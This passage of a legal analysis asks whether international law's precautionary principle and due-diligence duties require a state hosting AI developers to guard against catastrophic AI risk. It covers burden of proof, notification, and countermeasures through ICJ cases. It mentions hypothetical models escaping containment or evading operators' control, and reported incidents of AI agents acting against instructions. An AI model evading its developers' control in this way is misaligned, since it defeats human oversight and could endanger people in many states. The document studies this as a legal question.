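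In a dispute between A and B, each state would probably bring its own experts. Hungary and Slovakia did much the same in the Danube case, and the judges, after reading what they called an "impressive amount of scientific material", decided they did not need to say whose science was better. A court faced with rival AI experts might also avoid choosing between them. That would be a serious obstacle for B if B had to show reliable scientific evidence. It would matter less if B had to show only plausible indications, because a court can find a warning plausible without deciding that it is correct.

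The table applies the four thresholds to the three kinds of evidence, assuming that the duty covers harm from AI. The last column is hypothetical for catastrophic risk, since scientists have not agreed that such a risk exists.

| Threshold | Theoretical argument alone | Test results and real incidents | Broad scientific agreement that the risk exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence of injury | Not met | Met only for serious harm that an incident has already caused | Not met until serious harm occurs |
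| Established peril (for a plea of necessity) | Not met | Not met for catastrophe on the evidence of 2026 | Met only if scientists also agree that the harm is imminent or inevitable |
| Reliable scientific evidence of a risk | Not met | Arguably met for significant harm from unauthorised conduct, but not for extinction | Met |
| Plausible indications of a potential risk | Arguable if the theory explains how the harm would occur and applies to the model | Probably met for loss of control, but arguable for extinction | Met |

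## What precaution would require of a state that hosts AI developers

If a court holds that State A's duty to prevent harm covers AI, and that the evidence of danger is strong enough to trigger it, A's officials will need to know what the law expects of them. The most detailed guide is in paragraphs 281 to 299 of the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, circulated to the UN General Assembly in August 2025. The opinion is about greenhouse gases, so each step needs some adaptation before it can be applied to a company that trains AI models.

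### Rules, inspectors and information

Under paragraph 281, a state must have legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and must be vigilant enough to make them work. Under paragraph 282, the rules must also cover private operators. For A, this means a statute on large training runs and an agency with the staff and powers to enforce it. The agency would need advance notice of runs, access to the company's test results and incident records, and the power to send in its own inspectors and order changes. A voluntary promise by the company would not be enough, because A could not enforce it.

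If A has no such statute, its failure to legislate may itself be the breach. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) quotes the court as saying that a state may be responsible for failing to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions. It also reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights wants states to attach conditions to public money for polluting activities. By analogy, if A subsidises its company's data centres, it should require the company to follow safety rules in return.

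A also has to seek out scientific information. Most of the relevant information belongs to the company, so A would have to compel disclosure or test the models itself. Paragraph 283 excuses states that lack the capacity to obtain scientific information and act on it. A small country where a foreign developer rents a data centre might rely on that excuse, but a wealthy state with a leading AI industry could hardly. Paragraph 292 adds that limited means cannot justify undue delay.

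Under paragraph 286, states are expected to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk. For AI, that would probably include cutting a model off from the internet during dangerous tests, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and monitoring what its agents do. None of these measures proves that a model is safe, but if A did not require them, it would struggle to show that it had used "all the means at its disposal", the court's general test of diligence.

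### Assessing the risk before training

The court regards the environmental impact assessment as one example of a general rule that states must assess environmental risks. It leaves the content of the assessment largely to each state. In paragraph 298, it accepts that a state may assess many similar activities together, but considers that particularly significant projects also need individual study, including of their downstream effects. A state that hosts AI developers could therefore assess large-scale training in general and require separate studies of the few biggest runs. Those studies would have to cover what a model might do after release as well as what happens in the laboratory.

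In a 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken its obligation by building a road beside a river on the border with Nicaragua without first assessing the effects. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm, and Costa Rica did studies later, but the court required an assessment before the work began. On that reasoning, A could not make up for a missing assessment by testing the model after training.

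Assessing an AI model's risks in advance is difficult because developers cannot fully predict its abilities before they train it. A state could deal with most of the problem by requiring a forecast before the training run, tests at set points during it, and a fuller study before the company uses the model internally or releases it. *Pulp Mills* supports this kind of approach, since the court said that states must, where necessary, keep monitoring a project throughout its life. Waiting until release would be too late for some dangers. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) on its AI convention notes that certain risks can be addressed effectively only at the design stage.

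### Notifying and consulting other states

Paragraph 299 requires a state to notify and consult others when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is necessary to decide on preventive measures. State A would have to tell State B about the training run, describe the danger and the proposed safeguards, and consider B's reply in good faith. If the harm could reach every country, consulting 190 states separately would be impractical, so A might have to give notice through an international body.

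Much of the information a state would share would be commercially valuable or useful to hackers. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities allow a state to withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, as long as it provides as much as it can in good faith. The articles also give the affected state up to six months to respond before the other state authorises the activity. Six months may suit a dam but is a long time in AI development. The court did not adopt this figure, so a shorter period could be reasonable.

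Under the Commission's articles, A would have to hear B's views. If the two states could not agree, A could still authorise the activity but would have to take B's interests into account.

### When A might have to stop the training

None of these steps is a ban. The Commission's articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit, and they require a state to prevent significant harm or "at any event to minimize the risk thereof". A country may run a nuclear power station near a border if it takes enough care, and the same approach would allow A's company to keep training models.

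A temporary halt is easier to justify. If the company has not completed its assessment, or refuses to let inspectors in, A cannot know whether the safeguards are adequate. It would then have to withhold permission until it could find out.

The duty might require a longer ban if lesser measures clearly failed. Suppose tests showed that a model repeatedly broke out of the strongest containment available, and nobody knew how to stop it. More supervision would do little good, so A might be able to meet its duty of best efforts only by stopping the work. B would need much more evidence than a first plausible warning to show that the duty required this.

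The company's own commitments could also help B. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those limits. If A's company had made that promise and A knowingly let the company exceed its own limit, A would struggle to argue that a demand to halt was unreasonable.

### How non-binding standards count

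In paragraph 287 of the climate opinion, the court held that states must take current standards into account when they assess environmental risks, and that these standards may come from non-binding norms, including recommended technical practices. A non-binding guideline on AI can therefore help a court decide what a careful state would do. If many governments recommend testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, state A should be able to explain why it does not require such tests.

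B can use a standard in this way without proving opinio juris, which it would need to prove only if it argued that the standard had itself become custom. Non-binding AI instruments are therefore much more useful to B as evidence of what diligence involves than as evidence of a new rule.

According to Verfassungsblog, the court considered that full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties suggests that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties too. AI still has no comparable treaty that A could follow to get the same benefit, or that B could cite as an agreed minimum.

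### The Council of Europe convention

The closest thing to such a treaty is the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024). The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the convention is also open to countries outside Europe. Article 16 requires parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use. These requirements are close to what the court's list would require of A.

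Article 16(4) goes further and requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party only has to consider a ban, and the clause does not mention development. Article 16 also requires parties to take account of the severity and probability of possible harm, but it includes no rule, such as Principle 15, for cases where nobody can estimate the probability.

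The convention does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A would say that its company's training run is research. B could answer that a model might escape during testing and kill people, which would bring the training run within the exception. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

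Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention can either apply its principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, according to a Dutch government treaty record (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the convention's treatment of public and private actors partly to the setting in which states negotiated it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects that exempting most private-sector activity will limit the convention's effectiveness.

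The convention is also not in force. According to the legal journal eucrim, it needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026, but in late October Overheid.nl still listed no other ratification among the 21 signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom have signed, while China has not. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of the delay, notes that signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It adds that signing improves governments' reputations without requiring them to change their laws immediately. Such signatures are weak evidence that states feel bound.

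### National laws and declarations

The EU's AI Act provides much stronger enforcement powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The developer must evaluate such a model, mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test the model itself and, where necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Much of this would satisfy paragraph 281. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it might not cover a model still in training in A.

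The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", a test that sounds stricter than "plausible indications". By contrast, the safety chapter of the Act's voluntary code of practice expressly recognises the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. Several leading developers have signed the code, but companies' signatures are not evidence of opinio juris. B could still cite the code as a technical standard.

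Precaution is written into the EU's founding treaties, and the American Enterprise Institute paper *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes the AI Act as a product of that tradition. But legislators can act on a principle of EU law without accepting that international law imposes it on every country.

In the United States, individual states have gone furthest in regulating catastrophic AI risk. Druzin and colleagues recount that California's governor vetoed a bill on the subject in September 2024. A year later, he signed a narrower one, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to mass casualties or very large losses, which is close to what B fears. WXXI News reported in October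 2026 that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws are examples of what A could do, but they do not show that the United States accepts an international duty, since the federal government denies that precaution is customary law.

The federal government has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is not legally enforceable, so by itself it would not meet the standard in paragraph 281. Its voluntary form also suggests that the government did not believe the law required it to act.

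A few days earlier, according to Axios, the United States had announced an AI-incident channel and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. These arrangements resemble the notification and consultation in paragraph 299. But the two governments could have set them up for purely diplomatic reasons, and the reported terms include no acknowledgement that either owed the other a warning.

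In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". B can use this to show that a signatory knew of the risk, but the declaration does not legally commit signatories to prevent it.

The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports a more demanding proposal. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that host AI development to agree on things AI must never be allowed to do, and called for independent verification. He said that AI which escapes its testing environment is "too powerful". Türk does not speak for any state, and his request that governments agree on red lines implies that they have not yet done so. An earlier campaign, signed by more than 200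 public figures, had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026. The Next Web adds that the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act restrict how people use AI but do not limit a system's capabilities.

The next declaration addressed a different risk. According to UA.News' *Turkey launches AI climate initiative in Antalya*, the voluntary text that Turkey launched at the COP31 climate summit covers AI's uses for climate policy and its environmental costs, such as data centres' electricity and water use. Nine states had formally supported it, but the United States, China and the EU had not.

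None of these instruments shows that states accept a legal duty to take precautions against losing control of AI. But governments keep choosing similar measures, especially risk assessment, testing, incident reporting and outside checks. B can argue that this overlap shows what a reasonable host state would do, even if each government acted for policy reasons.

### The benefits that precaution might forfeit

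Critics such as John McGinnis think precaution gives up benefits that are certain to guard against a danger that is speculative. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, 2019) argues that restricting AI until somebody proves it safe would slow economic growth and delay improvements in fields such as health care and transport. It recommends that governments start by assuming that most innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. AEI adds that precaution can distort regulators' priorities and justify protectionism, and it recommends regulating specific applications of AI case by case.

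Castro and McLaughlin criticize the strong version of precaution, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Due diligence would let the company continue while A inspects and tests. A review might still delay a useful model by several months, and some patients might go without a treatment the model would have helped discover. But A should count only the benefits lost through that delay, not the total benefits of AI, unless it proposes to give them all up.

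Regulating applications makes sense for a medical chatbot, whose dangers depend largely on how doctors and patients use it. But such regulation would not address B's main fear, because a model that escapes during training causes harm before anyone has chosen an application.

Principle 15's limit to "cost-effective" measures answers part of the objection. Suppose A is considering two safeguards that would reduce the risk of escape by the same amount, one costing $10 million and the other $100 million. A can choose the cheaper one without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A full cost-benefit test would also require A to decide whether the $10 million was worth spending, which A could not do without putting some figure on the risk. Under Principle 15, A may reject the more expensive safeguard but may not reject both merely because nobody can calculate the benefit.

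Principle 15 does not specify how much protection A should aim for, however, and costs matter again in setting that level. In paragraph 286, the International Court of Justice accepted that the cost of technology may be crucial in deciding what a state can reasonably do. Under the Commission's articles, two states seeking a fair balance over a hazardous activity are also to consider its social and economic advantages. McGinnis's argument can therefore support lighter or cheaper measures, but it does not justify A in taking no measures.

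### Sunstein and the risks on every side

Cass Sunstein objects to strong precaution more for its logic than its expense. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that it forbids every option, because regulation also creates risks. A regulator that demands years of drug trials protects patients from dangerous medicines but leaves other patients to die waiting for good ones. People think the principle provides clear guidance, he says, only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest.

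This is a powerful argument against banning a model until its developer proves it harmless, but a weaker one against a duty to investigate, since an inspection rarely creates a danger comparable to the one it is meant to find. An inspection could create such a danger if, for instance, A's agency copied a model's weights and hackers stole them. Paragraph 286 covers this kind of problem, since under it states are expected to show "prudence and caution" when they use technologies that pose further risks.

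Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, Sunstein accepts a margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability. He thinks it can then be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, a rule decision theorists call maximin. He adds that governments should consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

Secure computers and outside audits pass this test easily, because they cost little compared with training a leading model and their worst case is mild. A permanent halt is harder to justify, because if AI might also prevent a catastrophic pandemic, halting and continuing both have terrible worst cases, and maximin cannot be used to choose between them.

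### Whether slowing one state makes things worse

A may finally argue that its restraint would be dangerous. If it slowed its own company, a less careful developer elsewhere could build the same model first. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis warned that regulating AI research would strengthen the world's worst governments, because military power depends increasingly on computing. In its commentary on safe innovation, the Council of Europe similarly warns that a poor environment for responsible innovation could leave the field to "more reckless approaches", but it recommends that developers test their systems under official supervision.

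The argument has some legal weight, since due diligence calls for measures that can be expected to work. If a halt in A merely moved the same training to a state with weaker rules, B might be no safer. But A would have to show that a rival was close behind and less careful, and that the rival would not slow down if A halted, even though A's own progress might be one reason the rival is hurrying.

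The argument also applies mainly to halts and long delays. A could require inspections, incident reports and protection against theft without losing much of its lead. Better security may even preserve that lead, because a rival that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training.

Every state with an AI industry could make the same argument, and if courts accepted it from all of them, none would have to take precautions. The climate opinion dealt with a similar problem, because one state's actions seldom decide what happens to the climate. The court still required each state to do its part, and it relied on the duty to co-operate to combine their efforts. Under paragraph 304, states must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action, though they do not have to conclude treaties. If A says that a halt would only help its rivals, B can ask whether A has offered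 to negotiate one that would apply to them too.

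## Proving a breach and answering it with countermeasures

If A will not negotiate and the training continues, B has to decide whether to accuse A of breaking international law. Suppose the facts are about as favourable to B as they are likely to be. A's officials have again ignored a report by the company's researchers that the model may evade its operators' control. A has no statute on large training runs, and when B asked about safeguards, A replied that the information was secret.

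Whether this is a breach depends on the legal status of precaution. Each row of the table assumes one view of that status is correct.

| If precaution... | Obligation B would name | What B must prove | What A could answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is an independent customary rule | The rule itself: A may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against a serious or irreversible threat | The rule extends to AI, the threat is credible, and A delayed because of uncertainty | The rule is only environmental, A persistently objected to it, or A had other reasons for waiting | B wins if the court extends the rule to AI and A's own records cite uncertainty; otherwise B probably loses |
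| is part of due diligence | The customary duty to prevent significant harm to other states | The duty covers harm from AI, there were plausible indications of a risk, and A knew or should have known of them but failed to take reasonable care | The duty covers only environmental harm, or A's supervision was adequate | B's best claim, which depends mainly on whether the duty covers AI |
| only helps interpret treaties | A treaty duty that binds both states, such as the duty to protect life | The treaty protects people in B, its wording allows a cautious reading, and A fell short of it | The wording does not stretch that far, or A owes the duty only to people on its own territory | B probably loses |
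| binds only where a treaty says so | A precaution clause in a treaty that covers the activity | Both states are parties, and the clause covers training AI models | No treaty in force contains such a clause | B loses on precaution and has to rely on ordinary prevention |

An independent rule may not be B's best option, because a rule modelled on Principle 15 forbids only one reason for inaction, scientific uncertainty. If A's ministers held back because they wanted their company to finish ahead of a foreign rival, A might not have breached the rule, even though that motive is worse. B would also need evidence of the ministers' reasons, which is in A's files.

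A's motive matters much less under due diligence, because a court compares what A did with what a careful state would have done. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) explains that a state can be negligent without intending harm or even knowing of the risk, as long as it should have known. The private company need not have broken international law either, which helps B because international law places few obligations on companies. If a court accepts that the duty to prevent covers harm done through software, A has almost no defence, because its government read a warning and did nothing.

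If precaution only helps to interpret treaties, it can do little more than settle close questions. Suppose a treaty requires A to protect people from foreseeable threats to life. Precaution could help persuade a court that a danger reported by the company's own researchers is foreseeable, even though nobody can calculate its probability. It could not make A a party to the treaty or extend A's duties to people in B.

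On the narrowest view, the existing clauses on fishing and waste dumping do not help B. B could still bring a claim under the duty to prevent without mentioning precaution, but it would then need reliable scientific evidence of a risk. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 might support a demand for better security, but not one for precautions against a catastrophe.

### The burden of proof

If the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Ambrus (2012) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof* that one interpretation of precaution shifts this burden. Under that interpretation, A would have to prove that the training was safe.

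Argentina tried a similar argument before the International Court of Justice in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). It claimed that the 1975 treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove its mill would do no significant damage. It also argued that the treaty placed the burden of proof equally on both states. The court rejected both arguments. It restated the ordinary rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it (para. 162), and added that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting the treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof (para. 164).

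Under the judgment, B may still not have to prove everything itself. The court found nothing in the 1975 treaty to support shifting the burden, as Argentina wanted, so states can shift it by agreeing on a treaty that does. The ordinary rule also applies to both sides, so if A claims that one of its agencies examined the model and found it harmless, A has to prove that the examination took place. Under paragraph 163, the court also expects the respondent to co-operate by providing evidence that could help resolve the dispute.

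*Pulp Mills* suggests that B should first accuse A of failing to require an assessment of the training run and failing to notify other states. In that case, Argentina proved that Uruguay had not informed the two countries' joint river commission as the treaty required, but it did not prove that the mill had harmed the river. B could probably show A's failures from public sources, whereas most evidence about the model itself is inside the company.

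Courts have sometimes placed the burden of proof on the accused state. Besson cites a 2022 judgment in which the International Court of Justice presumed that a state's lack of diligence in territory it occupied had caused the harm there, unless the state could prove otherwise. But that presumption concerned compensation for a breach the court had already established. In its climate opinion, the court held that a state outside the climate treaties has the burden of showing that its policies conform to its customary obligations. If most countries joined a treaty on advanced AI and A stayed out, B could ask a court to place the same burden on A.

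### When the other side holds the information

Judge Weeramantry proposed a more radical answer when he dissented from the order of the International Court of Justice (1995) on France's underground nuclear tests. New Zealand's scientific evidence came from three short investigations of Mururoa, one of France's two test atolls. New Zealand said France had permitted only these, and none at the other, Fangataufa, where the larger explosions took place. One team reported that the tests had opened fissures in the limestone, and another concluded that radioactive material could leak within 100 to 300 years. France replied that New Zealand was describing "disasters of Hollywoodian proportions" and that Mururoa was less radioactive than Paris.

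Because France held most of the information, Weeramantry described an alternative rule under which the court would treat the damage as established prima facie (on first impression) unless France proved that the tests were safe. He considered this rule well enough established for the court to apply, but he did not rely on it. He placed the burden on New Zealand and found that it had still made out a prima facie case.

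B can quote Weeramantry's reasoning, but it comes from a dissent, and the court declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills* fifteen years later. Weeramantry was also considering only whether New Zealand had shown enough to reopen an old case, not whether France had broken the law.

His argument only partly fits AI. A's company has test results and internal records that B has never seen, so it seems unfair to make B prove what they contain. But much of the uncertainty would remain even if the company published everything, because its own engineers do not know what a more capable model will do. Unequal access to information is a reason to make A disclose what it has, but not a reason to rule against A when both sides have the same evidence and neither can tell whether the model is dangerous.

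New Zealand avoided this problem in its alternative request, which asked the court to declare the tests unlawful until France had carried out an environmental impact assessment. Weeramantry pointed out that if the tests were as safe as France claimed, an assessment confirming this would defeat New Zealand's claim. B could make the same request. A would then have to produce a study, which it can do, but would not have to prove that nothing could go wrong.

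### Making developers prove safety

The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is the text most often associated with reversing the burden of proof, because it requires the proponents of a risky activity to justify it. But paragraph 11(b) applies only to activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, so someone must first show that such a risk is likely.

The Charter's paragraph is about whether a project should go ahead, not how an international court should decide a dispute between two states, so it is compatible with *Pulp Mills*. State A could require its company to prove a model safe before training it, while State B would still have to prove in court that A had failed to supervise the company. Weeramantry gave an example of a rule requiring proof of safety from the 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic. If France and the United Kingdom wanted to keep the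 option of dumping radioactive waste at sea, they had to report scientific studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life.

Proposals to make AI developers prove safety belong in the same category. Druzin and colleagues suggest such a requirement and cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. A could adopt a rule like this by statute, much as governments require drug companies to test medicines before selling them. The statute would have to specify which tests are enough, since no developer could rule out every danger.

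International law does not currently require A to pass such a statute. The strong version of precaution has too little support among states to be custom, and due diligence leaves A some choice in how to meet its obligations. But if A adopted the rule and then ignored it for a favoured company, B would have good evidence of carelessness.

### Inference from the Corfu Channel

*The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) gives B more practical help, because the International Court of Justice made allowance for missing evidence without reversing the burden of proof. Britain had no access to Albania's records and could not prove directly that Albania knew about the mines in its waters. According to the court's summary of the judgment, the mines' presence did not in itself shift the burden of proof or establish even prima facie responsibility. But when a state's exclusive control of its territory makes direct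 proof impossible, the victim may have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts told the court that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court inferred from this that Albania knew about the minelaying. Britain also alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but the court found the evidence too uncertain for so grave a charge. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, observed that the inferences accepted as proof of Albania's knowledge would not have proved complicity. It added that the court's approach shifted the burden of proof in practice.

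B should therefore accuse A of carelessness, not of deliberately sheltering a dangerous project. It could cite published reports of similar models acting against instructions, the absence of any agency with power to inspect the company, and A's refusal to describe its safeguards. A court might infer from these facts that A had a warning and never examined it. The 1949 judgment required that such an inference leave no room for reasonable doubt.

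Inference is less useful for proving what the model can do, because an official who watches a training run may learn very little from it, unlike a lookout who sees a boat laying mines. But if precaution is part of due diligence, B has to prove that there was a plausible warning and that A disregarded it, not that the model would have escaped, and inference is well suited to proving what a government knew and did.

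A's secrecy may count against it less than B hopes. In the same case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no adverse conclusion. B also cannot claim lack of access once a company has released a model, because B's own experts can then test it. B's argument for relying on inference is therefore strongest while the model is still in training.

### What precaution adds to a claim to countermeasures

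B may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. If a court is available, B could ask for interim measures. Weeramantry recalled that in 1973 the court ordered such measures against French atmospheric tests before deciding whether it had jurisdiction, but France continued testing.

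Without a court, B can start with measures that are unfriendly but lawful. It could recall its ambassador or, if no trade agreement prevents this, ban the company's products. Neither requires B to show a breach by A. B needs the law of countermeasures only if it wants to break an obligation it owes to A, for instance by suspending a treaty under which it supplies A with chipmaking equipment.

Besson confirms that a state may take countermeasures against a breach of due diligence, as against any other wrongful act. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the wrongful act, which in A's case is poor supervision, not the catastrophe B fears. They also cannot involve armed force. Besson rejects the view that a state may use force against another merely because the other state failed to prevent a third party's attack. B could not lawfully bomb the data centre in response to A's carelessness.

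If precaution is part of due diligence, B can date the breach earlier, to when A ignored a plausible but unconfirmed warning. It used to be less clear whether B could then respond immediately. Besson wrote in 2023 that a state generally breaches a preventive duty only once the harm has occurred, though she argued that courts should drop this condition for some duties. The climate opinion has since removed it for the duty to prevent environmental harm. If the same approach applies to AI, B could take countermeasures while the training is still under way.

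Precaution does not justify B's countermeasures if A has committed no breach. A state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment does so at its own risk, according to the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on hazardous activities. Suppose B stops supplying the equipment, and A later proves that a secret agency had tested the model thoroughly and required strong safeguards. A had taken reasonable care, so B has broken the supply treaty without an excuse, even if its suspicion seemed sensible.

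Precaution would not excuse B's mistake, even if B argued that it, too, was acting under uncertainty and that precaution meant not waiting. Precaution concerns uncertainty about a danger, and B was mistaken about what A had done. Precaution also does not release B from its treaties, just as it did not override the food-safety agreement in the hormones case.

B could also be wrong about the law even if its facts are correct. If a tribunal later held that the duty to prevent does not cover harm done through software, A would have breached no obligation by ignoring its researchers' warning, and B would be responsible for breaking the supply treaty. This risk is considerable while the scope of the duty remains unsettled.

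The Commission's articles reduce the danger of a mistake by requiring B to call on A to comply before taking countermeasures. B must normally also give notice of the countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights without that notice. If A responds with convincing test results, B learns of its mistake before breaking any treaty. A refusal to answer would be one more fact from which a court could infer that A was careless.

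### The care B owes in return

A real breach by A would not justify every response. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had wrongfully abandoned the joint project. Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting most of the river's water into its own canal, which the court held was also unlawful because it was disproportionate.

Suppose B's intelligence service decides to break into the company's computers and corrupt the training run. The operation might disable the monitoring that keeps the model contained, or let criminals copy the model's weights. B's engineers warn of these risks but cannot say how likely they are. Much like A, B would then strongly want to proceed despite a plausible warning of serious harm.

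B must meet the same standard of care that it demands of A when its actions could harm other countries. A countermeasure excuses only the breach of an obligation owed to the state that did wrong, so B would still have a duty to prevent harm to a third country, State C. If that duty requires A to take uncertain warnings about AI seriously, it requires B to do the same. In paragraph 285 of its climate opinion, the court recognised that a measure against climate change may create a risk of significant harm to other countries, and regarded sharing knowledge as a way to reduce that risk.

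B could try to argue that it was suspending its duty of care towards A as part of the countermeasure. The operation would still have to be proportionate and respect fundamental human rights, so B could not knowingly endanger patients in A's hospitals to stop a training run. Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, because their purpose is to make A comply. Destroying a model that took months to train is much harder to undo than suspending deliveries of equipment, which B can resume within weeks.

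If the operation went wrong and harmed C, B could not argue that it had only supervised others, because its own agents had acted. C would have to prove what those agents did, but B would hold the records. C could then ask a court to let it rely on inference as freely as B had wanted to against A.
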